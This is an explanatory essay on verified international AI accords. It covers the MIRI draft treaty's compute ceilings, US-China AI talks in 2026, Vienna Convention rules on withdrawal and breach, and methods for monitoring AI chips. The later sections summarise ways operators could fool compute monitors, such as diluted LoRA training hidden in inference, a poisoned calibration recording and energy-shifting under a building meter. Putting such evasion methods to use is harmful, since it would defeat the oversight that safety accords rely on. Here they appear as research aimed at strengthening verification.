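# Verified international AI accords and the treatment of those who openly reject their safety norms

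## What a verified AI accord is and what exists today

An AI accord is an agreement between states, or between companies, on how they will build or use artificial intelligence. Some accords would be legally binding, like a treaty. Others are voluntary, like the White House Accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026. An accord sets safety norms, which are shared standards of conduct meant to prevent serious harm from AI, such as a limit on the size of the systems anyone trains or a duty to report accidents. A state that has joined an accord is called a party to it, and any other state is called a non-party.

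A verified accord also gives its members a way to check whether the others are complying. Verification includes any method they use to do this, from on-site inspections to satellite photographs. Enforcement is what they do about a breach once they have found it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on how well states can verify each other's compliance.

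Verification is mainly a way to detect secret cheating. It helps less when a state or company openly rejects a norm and keeps building, since everyone already knows. The parties must then decide whether that actor may still buy the chips, use the services and enjoy the other advantages that later commitments create, though it has given up nothing for them. No binding, verified international accord on AI is known to exist as of early December 2026, so there is no direct evidence of how open refusal would be handled under one. The indirect evidence comes from draft treaties, company pledges, formal models and older agreements on arms, ozone, trade and finance.

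### A limit, a check and a response

The fullest drafts of such an accord come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. One of them, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its rule on training is a convenient example because the draft covers the limit, the check and the response in separate articles.

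Under Article IV, each party bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A training run is a computation that adjusts an AI system's internal parameters to improve its performance; the term covers both the first large run and later refinement. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and a run's size is the total number of these operations. A party must report any planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before the run starts. Smaller runs are free of oversight.

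Article V provides for checking whether parties obey the limit. Each party must move any group of AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to the agency, which may monitor and inspect them. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Inspectors who find an undeclared facility have no power to close it. Article XI covers settling disputes, and Article XII covers the "Protective Actions" that parties may take if the dispute process fails.

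An accord can have any one of these three without the others. Two governments might promise to observe the same ceiling but admit no inspectors. Inspectors might also prove a breach that no party is willing to punish. It therefore helps to check which of the three any announcement about AI cooperation contains.

The drafters describe themselves as "not policymakers", admit that they are not well versed in international law, and call their thresholds guesses that need further study. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a separate and more developed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but has the United States and China lead a coalition and serve as the first members of its executive council. The MIRI draft treaty instead has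 a council of fifteen, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties fill by election.

No state backs either proposal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they present theirs as an end goal to be reached in stages. Both proposals start from one institute's view that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. That view explains why the limit on training computation is so low. By the team's figures, two models already in public use exceeded it: DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. A reader who thinks extinction unlikely could accept the inspections and still reject the limit.

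### Why the checks fall on chips

An AI system depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone who has the algorithms and data can copy them quickly and carry them across a border undetected, whereas chips are physical objects. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the chips. They argue that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that a frontier developer needs thousands of them, and that the supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to count new chips as they leave a small number of factories. Large installations also use a lot of electricity, and the team lists power consumption among the signs that intelligence agencies could use to find undeclared chips.

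The number of chips someone has determines how quickly they could pass the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. A single H100 at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to perform that many. Sixteen, the most that an owner could keep outside a declared facility, would need two years, and a thousand would need twelve days. Real training falls well short of the rated speed. At half of it, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, each of these times doubles. Breaking the ceiling within weeks therefore requires a building full of chips and a power supply to match. An owner who keeps to the limit of sixteen would have spent around $500,000 on hardware, at the 2025 price in the draft treaty, and would have to wait years for one run of that size.

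Computation is only a loose measure of danger, however. Better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable system with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems every year. Both MIRI texts therefore let officials revise the thresholds, and both also restrict some research, which is far harder to observe from outside than a data centre.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar view of what inspectors could check, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They think states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built monitoring hardware inside the data centres, plus a jointly verified facility that could run checks on sensitive material without exposing it. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices that use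 AI in sensitive fields such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Aaron Scher is an author of both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent. Both studies suggest that monitoring chips is a good way to check how large a system somebody trains, but not how an army uses it afterwards.

### Why a promise is not enough

A government that accepts a ceiling on training forgoes useful systems and, if it is ahead, may lose its lead. It gets safety in return only if its rivals stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might delay dangerous systems by about six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement against anyone else, would delay them by perhaps a couple of years. Others would then build the dangerous systems anyway, and the governments that held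 back would have given up these benefits without becoming safer.

Restraint is therefore rational for each side only if it believes the other is also holding back. A promise is weak evidence of this, because a side that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Inspections could provide better evidence, but inspectors may learn things the host would rather keep secret, and the side that thinks it is ahead has more to hide.

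President Trump voiced this last worry after he met President Xi Jinping of China in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He put the American lead at a year or more, at least twice the gap the MIRI team had estimated ten months earlier. Such estimates matter in negotiations because a government that believes it has a long lead also believes it would give up more in a deal.

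### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement included the affirmation and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* (2024). The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the talks resumed, described the Lima affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

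After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a line of communication for AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both passages. They match almost word for word, except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for the technology) where the Chinese one has "AI". Neither passage limits what anyone may build or grants a right to inspect anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that they had already held a first session and would hold the next before the end of November.

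The incident channel is the more practical half, but much about it is still open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A working line could well prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not verify anything, because the side that has had the accident decides whether to report it.

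The two governments also differ on where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations at the centre of it (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

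Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) noted that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

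After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military operation by itself. This would count as a safety norm, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted words do not mention the military. The Shenzhen understanding is thus broader than the 2024 Lima commitment but has a weaker basis, since both governments put the Lima commitment in writing. Even a written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be hard to check, because counting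 chips cannot show whether an officer approved an attack.

On his return to Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is a change of tone from a president who had resisted regulation. It may lead to an agreement, but so far it has no terms for either side to comply with.

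Meanwhile, the American government has continued to restrict chips unilaterally. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The controls apply to the same hardware that inspectors would count under the MIRI proposals, but they serve to keep the United States ahead and don't assure either country about what the other is doing.

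It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session; the accounts of the Shenzhen summit in KJZZ, VOA and The Straits Times do not mention one. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

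## The ways a state or company can disregard a safety norm

A government that dislikes a limit on AI can break it in secret, decline to join the accord, object while the norm is taking shape, withdraw after giving notice, or remain a member and openly ignore it. All five can end with the same data centre running the same computation, so they may be equally dangerous. They differ in what other governments can see and in what the law allows those governments to do in response.

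| Conduct | What others can observe | What treaty law calls it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret violation | Nothing at first, then whatever inspectors or intelligence agencies find | A breach, and a "material" one if the broken provision is essential to the treaty's purpose |
| Refusal to join | The missing signature or ratification, but little of what the state is building | No breach; the state is a "third State" |
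| Objection from the start | Public statements made while the norm is forming | A reservation, if the state joins the treaty; persistent objection, if the norm is customary law |
| Announced withdrawal | A dated notice, often with reasons | Lawful if it follows the treaty's terms, otherwise a repudiation |
| Open breach by a party that stays in | The forbidden conduct, or a public refusal to admit inspectors | A material breach, on the same test as for a secret violation |

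A covert violator claims to accept a norm but secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and kept a large weapons programme running. An open rejecter both says publicly that it does not accept a norm and acts accordingly. A government that denounces a training limit but never exceeds it is only a critic, and one that declines to sign an accord may have reasons unrelated to safety.

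When a state openly rejects a safety norm by staying out of an accord, other governments know its position but may have little idea how far its work has progressed, because a non-party has no duty to admit inspectors. A party that openly breaks a limit may still have inspectors at its declared sites, which makes it easier to watch than a state that never joined. But it may also turn them away, as Russia did in 2023 under New START, a nuclear arms treaty it had not left.

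### A treaty needs consent

The main rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the State Department accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. For obligations, Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a Japanese or French run above that size would not violate the ban. Even a signature may not be enough to bind a state, since many treaties also require ratification. Until a signatory ratifies, Article 18 obliges it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

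Rights are easier to grant, because Article 36 presumes that a non-party assents unless it indicates otherwise. The non-party must then meet any conditions attached to the right. Under Article 37, the parties cannot revoke the right if they meant it to be irrevocable. An AI accord that offers chips or safety research to non-parties should therefore state that the offer is conditional and can end. These articles do not oblige the parties to make such an offer, although other treaties, such as trade agreements, may restrict how they discriminate.

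The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements between states under international law. It therefore does not cover the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI, although Article 3 preserves any legal force such an agreement might have on other grounds. It also does not cover declarations that governments sign without intending to be bound. A government that goes back on such a declaration may lose trust, but the Convention's remedies for breach do not apply.

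Companies cannot be parties to a treaty, so it applies to them through their governments. Under the MIRI draft treaty, each state bans large training runs. A company that went ahead with one anyway would be defying its own government, and the state would be in breach if it let the run continue. A company that turns down a voluntary code, as Meta did with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, breaks no treaty.

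### Objecting while a norm is forming

Customary law comes from what states generally do and accept as law. It needs no signature, and it can bind a state that stayed silent while the custom formed. Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming custom, so the rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty if enough states come to treat it as law for everyone.

Under the persistent-objector rule, a state can exempt itself from a rule of customary international law only if it objects while the rule is still forming. It must object clearly, let other states know, and keep objecting. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, treats this as an exceptional case in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), because customary rules otherwise bind all states.

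Lawyers disagree about whether a state can exempt itself from a customary rule by persistently objecting as the rule forms. Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* describes this exemption rule as well known but controversial, and reports that its existence has been disputed both inside the commission and in the wider literature. For AI the issue is still hypothetical, because no customary rule limits how large a system anyone may train. But a state that repeatedly opposed such limits at international meetings now would be building a record that could later support an exemption. The record would be weaker if the state had opposed only a UN agency and never the limits themselves.

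A state can also object to a norm from inside a treaty. It may join with a reservation, a statement that it excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. It may also refuse a later amendment. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party that does so remains bound by the old terms unless the treaty provides otherwise. Norway has used a comparable arrangement in the whaling convention. It objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, remained a member, and has hunted whales commercially since 1993 without breaking the convention. Similarly, if the members of an AI accord agreed to lower the training ceiling as algorithms improved, one member could keep the higher ceiling and remain in the accord, unless the original text ruled out opting out.

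### Leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty as its terms allow or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 44 normally prevents a state from withdrawing from only the clauses it dislikes.

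A state that follows a treaty's withdrawal procedure does not breach the treaty, even if its departure is unwelcome. Japan gave notice in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention, left at the end of June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting the next day. Other governments protested, but Japan had not broken any commitment.

A notice period for withdrawal gives the remaining parties time to negotiate or prepare, because the limits still bind the departing state until the period ends. That state can also use the time to assemble chips. With a thousand H100s ready, it could finish a training run above the MIRI draft treaty's compute ceiling less than a month after lawfully withdrawing.

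### Breach, and who may respond

Article 60(3) of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The International Law Commission wrote in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which the Convention developed, that an unjustified repudiation would automatically be a material breach. If a party announces that it no longer considers itself bound and has no lawful ground for leaving, the others can therefore establish a material breach without proving that it has trained any AI system.

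If one state materially breaches a two-state treaty, the other can invoke the breach as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. Suppose instead that five states have agreed on a training ceiling and one openly exceeds it. Under Article 60(2)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other four can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the offender or among all five. Under Article 60(2)(b), a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

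That second remedy suits a trade agreement, where the injured state can withdraw tariff cuts from the offender and keep them for everyone else. It does little for a limit on training, because a state that exceeds the ceiling in response to one country also breaks its promise to the other three. The commission saw this difficulty in disarmament treaties, where a state could not rearm against the offender without violating its obligations to the innocent parties. Article 60(2)(c) addresses this by letting any party except the offender suspend the treaty for itself, without the others' agreement, if the treaty is of such a kind that one material breach radically changes every party's position.

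Whether an AI accord meets that test depends on what it regulates. A ceiling based on the belief that one dangerous system anywhere threatens everybody seems to meet it. An agreement to exchange incident reports does not, since one government's failure to report hardly changes what the others can safely do. Article 60(2)(c) also allows only suspension, so the treaty survives and the suspending party could resume its obligations.

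The commission was wary of making it too easy to leave a treaty, noting that governments had often decided to drop one for other reasons and then cited a violation as a pretext. It agreed that a breach, however serious, does not end a treaty by itself, and that a state cannot simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over. Under Article 65, a state invoking a breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A forbidden training run could take only weeks, but Article 60(4) preserves any provision on breach in the treaty itself, so drafters can write a faster procedure.

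Under Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may not respond to another party's breach by suspending or terminating the protections for people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. For example, a government may not mistreat prisoners of war because its enemy does. The International Law Commission's 1966 draft had no such exception, and states added it before they adopted the Convention. The exception probably doesn't cover a ceiling on AI training, which resembles an arms limit and protects people only indirectly. It would be more likely to cover a clause against letting AI systems attack civilians, in which case a breach by one army would not release the others.

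Article 60 covers only breaches by parties. A state that never joined the accord has not breached it, so the article gives members no right to suspend their own commitments, even if that state builds what they fear. They would need a withdrawal clause or a term in the accord written for that situation.

### Disputing a norm and disputing its application

The law classifies conduct by consent and breach, but it is less useful for judging whether a norm will survive a challenge. The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann have studied that question. They distinguish disputes over whether a norm is valid from disputes over how it applies in a particular situation. A government disputes the application of the ban on torture when it insists that a certain interrogation method is not torture, and disputes the ban's validity when it claims that torture is acceptable. In an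 AI accord, two states might disagree about whether generating training data counts towards the ceiling, which is a dispute over application. A state that thinks nobody should limit training rejects the norm itself.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (*Things we lost in the fire*, working paper, 2013) argued that disputes over how a norm applies leave the norm itself unquestioned, whereas disputes over whether it is valid often weaken it over time. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) then compared six cases. Four were contemporary: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, the duty to prosecute under the International Criminal Court, and the whaling moratorium. The other two were privateering (the licensing of private ships to seize enemy vessels) and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms were likely to weaken when challengers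 attacked their core claims, but they stayed robust under disputes about application unless those disputes became permanent.

The study also looked at why challengers move from the other kind of dispute to attacking a norm's validity. In the contemporary cases, this shift depended on how fair they thought international institutions' procedures were. In the historical cases, their relative power mattered. If the same holds for AI, a state that starts by complaining about who runs the inspections may end up rejecting the limits those inspections enforce.

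Six cases are a small basis for forecasting, and cause and effect are hard to separate because a norm already in decline may attract more attacks on its validity. The study also covered established norms, whereas most proposed limits on AI have no support yet for a challenger to erode. The finding about fairness is probably the most useful to anyone designing an accord, because it gives them a reason to ask whether an objector rejects safety as a goal, a particular rule, or the body that would apply it.

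### The refusals in Paris and at the United Nations

In February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris calling for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, although the declaration was not legally binding and set no limits on anyone.

The United States and Britain had largely different reasons for not signing the summit text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Britain signed separate statements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and it already had a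 state institute that tested advanced models for dangers. A penalty on everyone who failed to sign would have treated Britain's objections to this particular text the same as Vance's low priority for safety and general opposition to regulation.

That September, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The two speeches are compatible because the administration was willing to verify compliance with a safety norm as long as it led the work, but refused to give an international body authority over AI. Kratsios's objection might not apply to an accord under which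 American and Chinese inspectors checked each other directly, but it would apply to one that created a new international agency, as the MIRI draft treaty does.

### Two replies to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted to cooperate with China on pacing but keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had accepted a norm of this kind, so neither could breach one, but their replies give some idea of what each would object to in a negotiation.

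Trump called warnings that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. He also claimed that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is mostly a dispute about validity, because a limit has no purpose if the danger is invented. He had been less absolute a day earlier, when he told reporters "we can put guardrails" but thought the dangers were exaggerated and wanted to keep the American lead, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported.

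Two of his allies took a different position, accepting safety as a goal but leaving it to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, but he wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. His reply addressed only part of the request, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that the companies would also need the government's help with international coordination (CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Although a company can pause its own work without permission, it cannot negotiate a pause with China.

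By November, Trump's objection had changed. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but also said that "we have to watch it" and be careful, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This position is closer to Kratsios's complaint about international bodies than to a claim that the danger is a hoax. Anyone who classed the United States as an open rejecter of AI safety in September would have had to reconsider within ten weeks.

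Beijing replied by calling for cooperation but rejecting the terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because of its provisions against China. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

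China had already hinted at its terms. On 30 August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which often signals official thinking, demanded proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. It also called for all sides to jointly distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). These demands concern fairness and who decides, the kind of grievance that Zimmermann and colleagues found behind later attacks on norms. They leave room for a deal on equal terms, but may also be a polite way to avoid a deal.

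A dispute over distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, shows how hard it can be to classify such conduct. American security agencies accused Chinese developers that month of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models in this way. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as common practice among AI companies. The two governments therefore disagree about whether distillation breaks any norm at all. The text of a future accord would have to settle that question before anyone could call the practice a violation.

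### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. It has since engaged in several of the five kinds of conduct. In 1992, international inspectors found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the inspectors asked to examine two suspect sites early the next year, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

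The NPT allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it that June, one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 while still a party. On 10 January 2003, it revived the old notice and claimed that its withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect.

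It is still unsettled whether North Korea lawfully withdrew from the treaty. If the days before it suspended its original notice count toward the notice period, it left on 11 January 2003. If the notice period had to start again, its announcement was a repudiation and therefore a material breach. The treaty's members have never agreed on an answer, and at their conferences the chair has held North Korea's nameplate to avoid giving one. In 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. Even a valid withdrawal would not have excused its earlier violations, because under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for what it did as a party.

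North Korea claimed in 2003 that it was rejecting the inspectors, whom it called a tool of American policy, and that it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons. It tested one in October 2006. A government that believed the claim would have treated the case for almost four years as a dispute about the inspectors, when the norm itself was at stake.

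## What monitoring can show, and what it can miss

Like the inspectors in North Korea, inspectors under an AI accord would have two jobs. They would check that declared chips run only what their owner reports, and they would look for undeclared chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, and Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. They also think states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

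Two other reports reach similarly hopeful but conditional conclusions. Harack and colleagues expect verification to succeed for data centres only after a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access can make up for missing technology. But most of the methods they list still need years of research. The reports also share contributors, so they are not three independent assessments.

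### The register and the inspectors

Under Article V of the MIRI draft treaty, each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and send the agency a register of them. The register lists the chips' location, type, number, interconnections and any serial numbers. The party updates it at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips so that the agency can watch the move. Broken chips stay on the register until the agency certifies their destruction. Without that rule, an owner could report working chips as broken and install them elsewhere.

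Inspectors check a register mainly by counting. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once, visiting each data centre to count the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras partly make up for the lack of continuous monitoring.

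Chips could also report their own location. Several servers at known places would each send the chip a signal and time its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could answer from a different place. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language update of Scher and Thiergart's report from March 2026, warns that current chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. For now, inspectors would have to check the chips' locations in person.

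### How accurate the register must be

The accuracy inspectors need depends on how many chips it takes to break the limit. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second (the MIRI team assumed 50% in its cost estimates). At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days. Article IV also sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.

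| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |

These times assume that the chips lose no further speed by working together. The threshold of 16 chips suits the limit on new models better than the limit on post-training. Somebody with 16 unregistered chips could exceed the post-training limit on an existing model in half a year, without anyone having been required to declare the hardware.

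If a country has a million H100s and its register is wrong by 1%, the 10,000 missing chips could complete a forbidden run every three days, or about 125 a year. With an error of 0.1%, each run would take 29 days. To be sure that a run would take at least a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 80 of the million chips, an error of 0.008%. Even an honest owner could miss that target, because some chips are always in transit, under repair or waiting in boxes.

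A discrepancy of 10,000 chips could come from clerical errors or a secret data centre. Clerical errors would probably be spread over hundreds of sites, and scattered chips are not much use for a large run. But inspectors could not tell the two explanations apart from the register alone, so they would have to follow up discrepancies that look trivial as percentages.

A higher limit would make monitoring far easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^27, the same 10,000 missing chips would take eight years to complete one run. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and a run that just exceeds the MIRI limit is smaller than that. Their optimism therefore does not necessarily apply to the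 MIRI draft treaty.

### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out how the owner is using them. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, uses the same chips as training and much of the same arithmetic, so an owner who is secretly training a model can claim to be serving customers.

In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters contributed to its errors, and then an optimiser update, which adjusts the parameters. These extra steps change the pattern of current that the chip draws.

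In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise that pattern. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data. They used an external probe because the operator's software reads the chip's built-in sensors, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings.

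Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after teaching it the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. It caught only 48% to 88% in the fourth, diluted LoRA, which mixes short training updates into ordinary inference. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Adding a separate test for the brief dip in power that an update causes raised the detection rate for diluted LoRA to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

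A classifier of this kind depends on inspectors guessing how people will cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. His detector caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden inside inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip produced false alarms at that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would have about 2,700 a day. Inspectors would need some way to combine the signals before acting on them.

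Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method. The inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator might secretly run some training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and still raised no alarm on permitted work. Testing the detector with a known example of ordinary training did not expose the fault. So the recording session may need closer supervision than the months of monitoring that follow it.

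Both experiments used a single H200, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Neither experiment shows how well probes would work on thousands of chips running one job together.

### Measuring a whole building

A probe on every chip is intrusive, and a meter on the building's power supply would be simpler to install. The meter might show how much computing took place or the rhythm of training.

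Total energy use is weak evidence of whether a chip is doing hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden computing could go undetected even with a perfect meter. The energy an operation uses varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheater can therefore do the declared work with as little energy as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work, keeping the total at a level consistent with the declared work alone.

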